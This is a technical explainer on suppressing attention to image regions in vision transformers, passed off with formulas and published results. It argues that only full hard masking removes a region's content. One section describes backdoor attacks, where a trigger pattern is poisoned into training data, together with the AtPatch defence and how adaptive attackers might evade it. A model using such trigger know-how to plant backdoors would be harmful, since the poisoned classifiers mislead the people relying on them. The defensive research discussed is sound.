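# Making a vision transformer ignore an image region: what suppressing attention removes and what stays in the representation

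## How the content of an image region travels through a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a list of small squares and passes information between them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. It is almost unchanged from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating text. Vision transformers now classify photographs, outline objects, estimate depth and supply the visual input to many language models that answer questions about pictures.

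Information passes between the squares through attention, which uses explicit numbers that an engineer can inspect and overwrite. An easy way to try to make the network ignore part of an image, such as a misleading background or a dog's collar, is to lower the numbers that control how much the rest of the network takes from that part. Sometimes this removes the region's content from the result, but often the content only has less influence or reaches the result by another route.

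### From patches to tokens

The network first cuts the image into a grid of equal square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, 768 in the "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues and 1,280 in their "Huge" model. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The result is the patch's token. Before the first layer, pixels outside a patch have no effect on its token.

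Most models add a class token to gather information about the whole image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it contains nothing about the picture until attention adds information. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) explains that attention has to carry information from the patch tokens to the class token during training, because only the patch tokens vary between inputs and the training signal comes only from the class token.

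Some models also have register tokens. These too start as learned vectors tied to no patch, but the model normally discards them at the end. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) introduced them to vision transformers in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, after finding that large models overwrote the tokens of some background patches with little detail, using them to store information about the whole image. Registers give the model other tokens in which to store that information.

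### What one layer does

A Base-size vision transformer has 12 layers, and a Huge one has 32. Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward step.

In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first takes from the second. The value is what it takes. For all tokens at once, the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave is

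$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, and $d_k$ is the length of a single query or key (64 in the Base model). It is easier to follow for one token $i$ that takes from tokens $j$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

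The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, which grows as the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ align. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, with $m$ running over all tokens. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $A_{ij}$. When people write that one token "attends to" or "reads" another, they mean this weighted average.

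The softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so reducing the weight on an ignored region increases the weight elsewhere. It also gives every finite score, however low, a weight above zero.

Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The Base model has twelve heads per layer, or 144 in total. In a single pass, one collar patch receives a weight in every head from each of the 196 patches and the class token. That makes 144 × 197 = 28,368 weights, so "the attention on the collar" is not a single number.

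The layer then adds the heads' output to the token that was already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Next comes the feed-forward step, in which a small two-stage network (abbreviated MLP) processes each token on its own, and the layer adds that result as well:

$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_h W_O^h\sum_j A_{ij}^h\,v_j^h,\qquad x_i^{\text{next}}=x_i'+\mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

In these formulas $x_i$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, $h$ counts the heads, and $W_O^h$ is a learned matrix that converts a head's output back to full length. (A normalisation that rescales each token before both steps is left out.)

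Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They worked on language models, but the arithmetic is the same in vision transformers. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. They also pointed out that a head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it takes. A token can therefore put a large attention weight on the collar and gain almost nothing, if that head's value vector for the collar is close to zero.

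Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, reports that a small vision transformer trained to sort images into 100 categories reached 78.2% accuracy with attention and still reached 69.2% with its attention steps deleted. Without attention, each patch makes its prediction independently, and the patches of one image often gave predictions spread over the equivalent of more than 50 categories. Information from the collar's pixels is certain to stay in the collar's token only if the vision transformer has no attention steps.

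### Reading out a result

After the last layer, a model's designers choose which tokens to use. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fed only the class token to a classifier. Other designs average all the patch tokens instead, including Murphy's networks and, according to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), Swin Transformer and CPVT. A third option is to keep every patch token separate. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a widely used general-purpose vision model, evaluates the last layer's patch tokens this way for outlining objects and estimating depth. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), language models that must locate things in a picture or answer detailed questions also tend to receive all the patch tokens, while one global token may be enough for coarse classification. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead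 trains classifiers on the class token, the patch average and the registers joined end to end.

What "ignoring a region" requires depends on whether the model's output is read from the class token or from an average over the patch tokens. If no information from the collar's token ever reaches another token, the collar doesn't affect the class token, but it still affects the average because its own token is one of the 196 averaged.

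### One collar, two layers

Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a park, wearing a red collar that fits inside a single patch. Let $c$ be that patch's token, $f$ the token of a neighbouring patch of fur, and $g$ the class token. The network has two layers with one head each, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Before layer 1, only $c$ carries anything about the collar. In layer 1 the fur token puts a weight of 0.20 on $c$ and the class token a weight of 0.05. Both now carry some red, and $c$ still has its own content because of the residual connection. In layer 2 the class token puts a weight of 0.10 on $c$ and 0.30 on $f$. Collar content has now reached the class token in three ways:

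- directly in layer 1, with weight 0.05, and then onward in the class token's own residual stream;
- directly in layer 2, with weight 0.10;
- through the fur, with weight 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

Suppose an engineer now stops the class token from attending to the collar in both layers. This closes the two direct routes but leaves the route through the fur open. The class token's attention map would show zero on the collar, while information about its red color would still reach the class token. These weights are only a rough measure, because each route passes through different matrices, the feed-forward steps change the result nonlinearly, and the sum leaves out what the class token takes from itself. A real network has many more tokens that can relay information, and more layers in which they can do so. The largest model that Darcet and colleagues examined has 40 layers.

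Trained networks have heads that could fill these roles. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that even the lowest layers have both heads that attend to nearby patches and heads that attend across the image, while in the highest layers all heads attend widely. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) studied a model fine-tuned to judge whether two objects were the same, and found that tokens first attend mostly within their own object and only later across objects. If that order holds for ordinary photographs, the collar's content would spread over the dog before it reached the rest of the image.

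The content of an image region can sit in its own token, in the tokens of other patches, and in the class or register tokens. Raghu and colleagues compared final-layer tokens with the input image and found each most similar to the patch it started from, which is evidence that a region's content usually remains in its own token. But a token can also hold a good deal of information about other patches. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), a single patch token from the last layer was enough to classify the whole image correctly about 76% of the time, which would be hard to explain if the token held nothing from other patches.

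The class token has more sources than an attention map displays. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, write its output after an attention step as a sum, which for a model with registers comes to

$$o_{g}=\sum_{\text{patches}}A_{gi}v_i+\sum_{\text{registers}}A_{gj}v_j+A_{gg}v_g+x_g$$

where $x_g$ is what the class token had already accumulated. The usual picture of "where the model looks" plots the weights in the first term. Collar content that went into a register or into the class token three layers earlier sits in the other terms, and in the largest models those can outweigh the first.

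### Content that nobody copied

A network can also infer the collar from the rest of the image, without copying any information from the collar's region. For example, a leash that enters the frame at the height of the dog's neck suggests a collar, so a network that received none of the collar's pixels could still predict that one is probably there.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, give this an exact form. They train a network to cope with missing patches by making it imitate the predictions of the original network, which sees the full image. The best it can do is

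$$g(x_s)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\mid \mathbf{x}_s=x_s\right]$$

where $x_s$ stands for the visible patches, $f$ for the original network, and the right-hand side for the average prediction over all full images that agree with the visible part. Such a network fills the gap with what usually goes there.

Correlations between regions complicate any test of whether a region's content is gone. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, encounter this problem in photographs of birds, where beak colour and leg colour can be correlated. If the head's features predict leg colour, information may have leaked from the legs to the head, or the head's own appearance may be enough to predict it. They therefore compare the results with those of a network in which the head's features cannot contain information from leg pixels. That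 network can predict leg colour only through the correlation, so they count as leakage only the improvement over its predictions.

### Attending less and not depending

Two different statements now need separating. "The model attends less to the region" is a statement about attention weights, and bringing it about is suppression. "The features do not depend on the region" is a statement about the result, and here the word is removal. Split an image into the pixels $r$ of the region and the pixels $u$ of everything else, and let $z(r,u)$ be the features that someone reads out. Removal means that

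$$z(r,u)=z(r',u)\quad\text{for all } r,\,r'\text{ and } u$$

Replacing the red collar with a blue one, or with static, doesn't change any number in the readout. The network may still predict a collar from $u$, but the prediction will be the same whatever the collar looks like.

Suppressing attention to the collar does not guarantee that its content is removed. Other tokens can relay the content, and the collar's own token still holds it. Even if the class token could read the collar only by one direct route, a small attention weight would weaken the content without erasing it, because a vision transformer in normal use adds no random noise. If an engineer shrinks the collar's contribution to a hundredth of its former size, a later layer or a classifier can multiply it by a hundred and recover it, up to rounding error. Murphy makes the related point that information has no clear operational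 meaning in a deterministic system, so Murphy's method for measuring it adds noise to each head's output and penalizes the network for what gets through.

Attention weights can also mislead by being high for a region that contributes little. Covert and colleagues describe attention as only one component in a sequence of nonlinear operations. To make the other tokens independent of the missing patches, they block those tokens from attending to the patches in every layer.

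Whether to reduce a region's influence or erase it depends on the goal. The most common reason to do either is a misleading background. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by their pasture, and in Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of the training images show the bird against the background typical of its kind, water or land. If the aim is only to make fewer mistakes on a waterbird photographed in a forest, reducing the background's influence may be enough, and erasing it has a drawback. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that a network often needs the surroundings to find the object, even where they mislead it about what the object is. They therefore give the whole image to a first network and only the regions it selects to a second.

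Text in an image is a harder case. A model trained to match pictures with captions can respond to the word "cat" printed on a dog's blanket. Reducing attention to the text may be enough if it is there by accident. But someone trying to fool the model can still exploit a small remaining attention weight by choosing text that produces a stronger signal.

Suppressing attention does not help a classifier give honest explanations. Some classifiers explain a decision by assigning credit to parts of the object, such as a bird's wing or beak. The explanation is accurate only if the evidence credited to the wing came from the wing. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) painted over individual parts with the image's average colour and found that existing classifiers still gave those parts 75% to 95% of their original credit.

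## Lowering the attention weights on a region

An engineer can try to reduce how much a vision transformer takes from a region by changing the attention scores before the softmax or the attention weights after it. Some of these changes are the same operation, and one can make the model take more from the region instead.

Suppose the dog's fur token attends to only four patches in one head, with scores of 2 for the collar, 1 for another patch of fur, 0 for grass and −1 for sky. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

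### Multiplying, adding and shrinking

Call the set of patches to ignore $R$. One method multiplies their scores by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$s'_{ij}=\lambda\, s_{ij}\qquad (j\in R)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the collar's score drops from 2 to 0.2 and its weight from 0.64 to 0.23, which is still a large share. Even $\lambda = 0$ would leave the collar with a weight of 0.20, because zero is an ordinary score, the same one the grass has. Applying the factor of 0.1 to the sky instead raises its score from −1 to −0.1 and its weight from 0.03 to 0.08.

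This problem arises because zero has no special role in the softmax. Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, so scores of 12, 11, 10 and 9 are equivalent to the original ones, and so are −8, −9, −10 and −11. But multiplying the first score by 0.1 gives the collar a weight below 0.0001 in the first set and above 0.999 in the second. Many transformers add a learned bias vector to every key, which shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount. Because this shift doesn't affect the weights, training doesn't favor any particular position for zero. Whether and how strongly this method suppresses a region therefore varies between heads and tokens.

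Adding a negative number $b$, usually called a bias, avoids the problem:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+b\quad (j\in R),\qquad w'=\frac{w\,e^{b}}{1-w+w\,e^{b}}$$

Here $w$ is the region's total weight before the change and $w'$ is its weight afterwards. A bias of −5 lowers the collar's weight to about 0.01. Whatever the scores were, this bias divides the ratio of the region's weight to the weight on everything else by $e^5$, or about 148, so it can never raise the region's weight.

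The remaining option is to leave the scores alone and shrink the weights after the softmax by a factor $\alpha$. The engineer can then either renormalise, so that the token's weights add up to one again, or not:

$$A'_{ij}=\alpha A_{ij}\quad (j\in R),\qquad A''_{ij}=\frac{A'_{ij}}{\sum_m A'_{im}}$$

| Change | Collar | Fur | Grass | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1 |
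| Collar's score × 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Collar's score − 5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Collar's weight × 0.1, renormalised | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Collar's weight × 0.1, not renormalised | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Sky's score × 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced the renormalised version for language models as PASTA. A user highlights part of a prompt, and PASTA shrinks the attention weights on everything else. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) then showed that multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ and renormalising is equivalent to adding a bias of $\log\alpha$ to their scores, because $\alpha e^{s}=e^{s+\log\alpha}$ and renormalising only divides by a common total. A factor of 0.1 is equivalent to a bias of −2.3, and the bias of −5 is equivalent to a factor of 0.0067.

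Shrinking the region's weights without renormalising leaves the weights on the fur, grass and sky unchanged, but the fur token's attention weights then add up to only 42% of their usual total, which does not occur in training.

An engineer can also choose the result and work back to the bias. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpotLight, a method that sets the bias afresh in every head so that an instruction gets at least a chosen share of the attention. The same idea works as a ceiling. To bring a region from weight $w$ down to a target $t$, the bias has to be

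$$b=\log\frac{t\,(1-w)}{(1-t)\,w}$$

which for the collar and a target of 0.01 comes to −5.2. The bias has to be different for each token and head that reads the region, because each starts from a different $w$.

A bias that varies from patch to patch makes a soft mask. Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLM*, trained a model that answers questions about pictures to look at one box in the image at a time. A patch at distance $D$ from the box gets the bias

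$$\beta=-\alpha_s\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how fast the suppression grows with distance and $\alpha_s$ how strong it is. Patches inside the box have $D=0$ and lose nothing. On one question about a high-resolution photograph, the original model never answered correctly. Once the researchers supplied boxes around the two relevant objects and raised $\alpha_s$ to 4, it was right about 55% of the time. That is a single question, picked as an illustration. Across two high-resolution benchmarks the trained model gained about 4 points, with the bias switched off again after training.

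Ebouky and colleagues apply the bias only where text tokens attend to image tokens. Image tokens still attend to each other normally, and the patches outside the box keep their content. They chose this because the model has to use the whole image again as soon as it has finished with the box.

### AtMan: suppression as a measuring tool

The best-known use of score multiplication had a different purpose. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, wanted to find out which parts of an input a model's output depends on. They suppress one token at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes at producing a given target output. The relevance of token $i$ is

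$$E_i=L(\text{target}\mid i\text{ suppressed})-L(\text{target})$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives the target a lower probability. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the loss starts at 1.72, and the word "burgers" gets the highest relevance.

AtMan suppresses a token by multiplying every score on it by $1-f$, with a suppression factor $f$ of 0.9, so $\lambda$ is 0.1, as in the example above. It applies the same factor in every layer and head. It does not change the value vectors, which Deiseroth and colleagues regard as an advantage over blanking out part of the input, because the model never has to process an unnatural input.

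On images, suppressing single patches often failed. A panda covers many patches, and if the model loses one it can still recognise the panda from the others, so the loss hardly changes and no patch looks relevant. The resulting maps hit the object only occasionally and tended to mark patches at the edge of the image or object. AtMan therefore suppresses similar patches together. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two patches' embeddings, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When AtMan tests patch $i$, it multiplies the scores on patch $k$ by

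$$\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\cos(t_i,t_k) & \text{if }\cos(t_i,t_k)\ge 0.7\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t_i$ and $t_k$ are the embeddings. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its score. AtMan computes the similarities once, before the first layer, and uses them throughout.

Deiseroth and colleagues compared the relevance maps with outlines of objects in 27,871 photographs. On average, 65.5% of AtMan's relevance fell inside the outline, against 60.5% for the next best method and 58.3% for a gradient-based method designed for transformers. The margin looks modest because the objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a map that spread its relevance evenly would have scored about 56%. AtMan needs only ordinary forward passes, so it used less than half the memory of the gradient-based method. However, it runs one pass per patch, which takes one to three seconds for an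 image of 144 tokens, roughly ten times as long as the gradient-based method.

They also tried masking tokens entirely, and got worse maps at every setting they tested. The test measured overlap with an outline, and a large disturbance can produce a poor map because it changes so much, so these results don't show that gentle suppression removes more. In the appendix, they note that a score of zero still gives a positive weight, and they try adding a logarithm instead. This gave slightly better maps when they suppressed single patches and slightly worse ones when they used the similarity neighbourhood.

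AtMan is a weak tool for making a model ignore a region, for two reasons. First, any token with a negative attention score on the panda attended *more* to it under "suppression". Second, in the main image experiments, AtMan acted inside a language model, on image tokens that a separate vision encoder had already produced, so it could not undo any mixing between tokens in that encoder. A smaller test applied AtMan inside the image encoder of another model, BLIP, and 64.6% of the relevance fell inside the outlines.

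Scientific American reported that the German company Aleph Alpha, where several of the researchers worked, built AtMan into its language model in April 2023. Aleph Alpha's product documentation page, *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, also offers it as a way to suppress or amplify parts of a prompt. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat et al. (2024) present a competing method for explaining outputs, which traces relevance backwards through the network using about as much computation as a single backward pass. They report more faithful explanations than existing methods on several language models and on vision transformers.

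### Biases that a network learns

A fixed bias treats all heads alike, though some heads may need the surroundings and others may not. Much of the work on steering attention in images uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *FALIP* (2024) put a fixed mask into CLIP's attention to favour a chosen region. Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *LAS-CLIP*, let a small added network choose the bias separately for each head and each pair of tokens:

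$$B_{ij}=\tau\sum_c G_{ic}\,F_{jc}$$

The vector $F_j$ encodes whether patch $j$ lies inside a mask that the user supplies. The vector $G_i$, with entries between 0 and 1, comes from the token doing the reading, so the bias can depend on what that token contains. The number $\tau$ is a learned strength for each head and layer. It starts at zero, so the model starts out as ordinary CLIP. Training doesn't change CLIP's own parameters. The added network has about 116,000 parameters for a Base-size CLIP, and training it took two hours on two modest graphics cards.

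The Base-size model with the adapter classified 69.9% of images correctly when given a mask around the object, up from 66.5% without the adapter. FALIP reached 68.2%. Alpha-CLIP, which retrains the whole encoder with the mask as an extra input channel, reached 68.9%. Replacing the background with a solid colour and fine-tuning CLIP on such images lowered accuracy to 57.9%, a drop of 8.6 points, which is more than twice the 3.4 points the adapter gained by reducing attention to the background.

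A second task was to pick out the object that a phrase describes, such as "the book on the left". LAS-CLIP scored 57.5% on the RefCOCO benchmark, against 55.7% for Alpha-CLIP and 43.8% for FALIP. When all heads shared one bias instead of each having its own, the Base model's score on this task fell from 54.7% to 52.2%, although its classification accuracy rose by half a point.

Dinh-Duc and colleagues normally limit steering with a penalty that keeps the steered features close to CLIP's original ones. In a version that steered four layers, dropping the penalty raised the RefCOCO score from 57.3% to 58.2% but lowered the Base model's classification accuracy from 69.6% to 66.4%.

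LAS-CLIP's design cannot fully remove a region, because the standard version adds biases only in the last three layers, and those biases are finite. In a Base model, every token can attend to the whole image in the first nine layers. Consistent with this, when Dinh-Duc and colleagues supplied a mask around the wrong object, LAS-CLIP's heatmaps stayed closer to the object named in the text, while Alpha-CLIP's followed the mask. They reasonably count this as robustness, although the evidence comes from examples they selected. For someone who wants to remove everything outside the mask, it is a failure, because the model could still find an object there.

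### Repairing weights after the softmax

In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) suppress attention to defend against backdoor attacks. An attacker who can tamper with training data adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the images and labels those images with one class. The trained model then assigns that class to any image containing the trigger. In a vision transformer trained on handwritten digits, Weng and colleagues found that tokens put an average attention weight of 0.71 on the patches with the trigger. When they set the trigger's attention weights to zero in 100 images where the attack had worked, it still worked on only 3. When they did the same to other patches, one at a time, it still worked on an average of 99.3.

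AtPatch automates the repair. A separately trained detector looks at each layer's attention map and flags patches that draw suspiciously high weights. If it flags patch $k$, AtPatch replaces the weight on it with $Q_i$, the average weight that the patch gets in clean images, and scales up the rest:

$$A'_{ik}=Q_i,\qquad A'_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{1-Q_i}{1-A_{ik}}\quad (j\neq k)$$

If the collar were the trigger and its normal weight 0.05, the four weights in the example would become 0.05, 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09.

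Across nine combinations of image dataset and attack, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 0.1 percentage points. Without the scaling step, one attack on small colour photographs still succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% with it. This is because cutting a trigger's weight from 0.71 to 0.05 without scaling leaves the other weights at a total of 0.29. The trigger then supplies 0.05 out of 0.34, or 15% of what the token takes in, which is three times the intended share.

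This is strong evidence that lowering attention can change a model's behaviour. But the trigger keeps a normal weight, which is enough for the model to read it. Reducing attention to a moderate level stopped these attacks because they depended on excessive attention. Weng and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open threat, and a stronger trigger that works at an ordinary weight would be hard to detect.

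### Suppression built into the attention formula

None of the methods so far works without someone, or some detector, pointing out the region. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, change the attention formula itself, so that the network suppresses whatever scores low. Alongside the softmax they compute a "softmin", the softmax of the negated scores, which is largest where the score is lowest. They subtract one from the other:

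$$\tilde A_{ij}=\max\left(A^{+}_{ij}-\alpha A^{-}_{ij},\;10^{-10}\right),\qquad A^{\text{inhib}}_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sum_m \tilde A_{im}}$$

Here $A^+$ is the softmax, $A^-$ the softmin, and $\alpha$ a learned strength that starts at 1. In the example, the softmin is 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, so the differences are 0.61, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.61. The method raises the two negative differences to a floor of $10^{-10}$. After normalising, the weights are 0.80 for the collar, 0.20 for the fur, and about a ten-billionth each for the grass and sky. If the collar is the region to ignore, this makes the problem worse by increasing its weight. The method sharpens the network's existing attention pattern, so it depends on training to make that pattern a good one.

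Van der Wal and colleagues trained small vision transformers from scratch with the new attention and with standard attention. To measure focus, they kept only the strongest values in each model's relevance maps and calculated the share that fell on the object. At high cut-offs, this share was more than 25 percentage points higher with the new attention. The effect on decisions was much smaller. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest group, waterbirds on land, rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was 79.0% with the new attention and 78.9% without it. When they pasted objects onto unnatural backgrounds such as glaciers and canyons, the score of an object detector with the new attention stayed at 38.6, while that of the standard detector fell from 38.2 to 37.5.

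The gap between 25 points and 2 points may exist partly because these classifiers average over all the patch tokens, including those from the background.

Text can also do the steering. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, started from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, whose features tend to describe the most prominent object in a picture. They added six small cross-attention layers, in which patch tokens read from a text prompt instead of from each other:

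$$Z^{(\ell+1)}=Z^{(\ell)}+\tanh(\alpha_\ell)\,\mathrm{CA}\!\left(Z^{(\ell)},H_t\right)$$

Here $Z^{(\ell)}$ holds the patch tokens at layer $\ell$, $H_t$ holds the text, $\mathrm{CA}$ is cross-attention, and $\alpha_\ell$ is a learned gate. SteerViT adds information about the prompt to the patch tokens, which changes their keys and so shifts the attention weights without directly editing the scores.

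Ruthardt and colleagues used mosaics of four photographs to measure how well the class token's attention matched the outline of the object named in the prompt. The score rose from 14.3 to 50.2, where 100 is a perfect match. They also edited small objects into photographs of six scenes, such as a fruit bowl into a kitchen, and tested whether the model could find another picture of the scene with the same object. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 96.0%. Scaling the gates between 0 and 1 adjusts the strength of the effect, and a value of about 0.6 gave the best balance between steering and the general usefulness of the features.

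In a control experiment, the prompt named the *wrong* object, and accuracy on the fruit bowl fell by 48.3 points, to 47.7%. Guessing would give 20%, and DINOv2 without steering gets 43.7%. So telling the model to look at something else left the fruit bowl about as easy to find as it is without steering.

### Why a small weight is not deletion

A little algebra shows why content survives. In one head, let $v$ be the collar's value vector, $w$ the weight on it, and $a$ the weighted average of everything else the token reads. The head's output is

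$$h=(1-w)\,a+w\,v\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v=\frac{h-(1-w)\,a}{w}$$

Anyone who knows $a$ and $w$ can compute $v$ exactly from $h$ as long as $w$ is not zero, whether it is 0.64 or 0.01. Without knowing $w$, they can still find the direction from $a$ to $v$, because $h-a=w(v-a)$. That direction may be enough to tell a red collar from a blue one.

The network can also distinguish the colors without doing any division. Suppose one number in the value vector is +1 for a red collar and −1 for a blue one, and the corresponding number in $a$ is always 0.5. At the original weight of 0.64, the output is 0.82 for red and −0.47 for blue. After a bias of −5, it is 0.506 for red and 0.482 for blue. The difference has shrunk from 1.29 to 0.024, but a classifier with its threshold at 0.494 still classifies every collar correctly.

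This is the most favourable case for recovery. In practice $a$ is rarely constant, because the fur, grass and sky differ between photographs. If that number in $a$ varied by 0.1 from image to image, the variation would hide the 0.024, and a classifier reading this number alone would do little better than guess. Recovery depends on the size of $wv$ compared with how much $(1-w)a$ varies *in the same direction*. Tokens have hundreds of dimensions, so a classifier can look for a direction in which the collar varies but the surroundings hardly do. Whether such a direction exists has to be tested, so a small weight proves little about whether the collar can be recovered.

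Any error in $h$ also gets divided by $w$, including the error from rounding numbers to limited precision. The compact format bfloat16 has a rounding error of up to 0.4%, which at a weight of 0.01 becomes an error of up to about 40% in each recovered number. A classifier can average some of that away over many dimensions. In standard single precision, the corresponding error is under a thousandth of a percent, too small to prevent recovery.

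At extremely small weights, rounding starts to erase content. Single precision can't register Inhibited Self-Attention's ten-billionth when it is added to a number of ordinary size, so the sky's contribution to that head would mostly vanish. A bias of about −18 would do the same to the collar's contribution. But this is only a side effect of rounding. It depends on the number format and the size of $v$, and even a tiny contribution survives wherever $a$ is close to zero.

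Normalisation before the next step doesn't shrink the collar's traces relative to the rest of the token either, because it rescales both by the same factor. One head's $v$ may hold only part of what the collar's token contains, but the small contributions of many heads can add up.

A network that keeps training under suppression can also learn to undo it. If suppression cuts a weight to a hundredth of its original size, a value vector a hundred times as long restores the original contribution. The network can cancel a fixed bias of −5 even more simply, by raising the region's scores by 5. This may happen slowly, because gradients through a small weight are small, and it will happen only if the region helps with the task. A misleading background usually does help on the training images. LAS-CLIP and AtPatch avoid the problem because they don't change the original network's parameters.

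Trained models give some direct evidence that information about a region can remain in the representation when the region receives little attention. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that in the last layer, CLIP's class token concentrates on the centre of the image and attends so little to objects near the border that the model's output contained no meaningful trace of a dog there. Other tokens still attended to those objects. Shifting the class token's attention at test time, without retraining, reduced the problem, which it could not have done if the patch tokens had contained no information about the dog.

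Ruthardt and colleagues tested a version of SteerViT that adds the text only after DINOv2's last layer, when the image features are already final. It found the right object 93.3% of the time, nearly as often as the full system. The query image and all the candidates come with the same prompt, so the prompt can't indicate which candidate is correct. The information that separates a kitchen with a fruit bowl from other kitchens must therefore have been in DINOv2's final features already, even though the unsteered model made little use of it and succeeded only 43.7% of the time.

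To take $v$ out of the equation for every image and every number format, $w$ has to be exactly zero.

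## Blocking a region completely: which layers, which tokens, which direction

A hard mask sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero because $e^{-\infty}=0$, and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the example above, the dog's fur token had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the collar, another patch of fur, grass and sky. Masking the collar changes the weights to 0, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. None of the collar's value vector remains in that head's output, so no later step can amplify it.

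Programs often use a large negative number, such as minus one billion, instead of negative infinity, and Covert and colleagues describe both versions. The result is normally the same because, in single precision, a weight rounds to exactly zero once its score is about 104 below the highest score that the same token gives.

Setting one attention weight to zero blocks only one path for information from the region. To make the features independent of the region's pixels, the mask has to cover the right layers and tokens and block attention in the right direction.

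### When a hard mask amounts to removal

Let $R$ be the tokens of the masked patches and $U$ all the other tokens, including the class token and any registers. Suppose that in every head of every layer, each token in $U$ has a score of minus infinity for each token in $R$. Then a token in $U$ takes in

$$o_i=\sum_{j\in U}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\in U}e^{s_{im}}}\qquad (i\in U)$$

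Neither sum includes the masked tokens, so by induction over the layers, no token in $U$ depends on the region's pixels $r$ at any layer.

Before layer 1, each patch token in $U$ contains only the pixels of its own patch and its position embedding. The class and register tokens start as the same learned vectors for every image. So none of these tokens depends on $r$.

Suppose that no token in $U$ depends on $r$ when it enters a layer. The layer computes each token's query, key and value from that token alone, so for tokens in $U$ these don't depend on $r$ either. It follows from the formula that $o_i$ doesn't depend on $r$. The residual connection adds $o_i$ to the token's own content, and the normalisation and feed-forward steps process each token separately, so every token in $U$ is still independent of $r$ when it leaves the layer. The same argument applies to every later layer.

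A readout that uses only tokens in $U$ thus satisfies $z(r,u)=z(r',u)$, which is the definition of removal. Covert and colleagues state this result for their own masking method. It holds for any learned parameters, even when an attacker has chosen the pixels.

The proof relies on several conditions that real systems can break:

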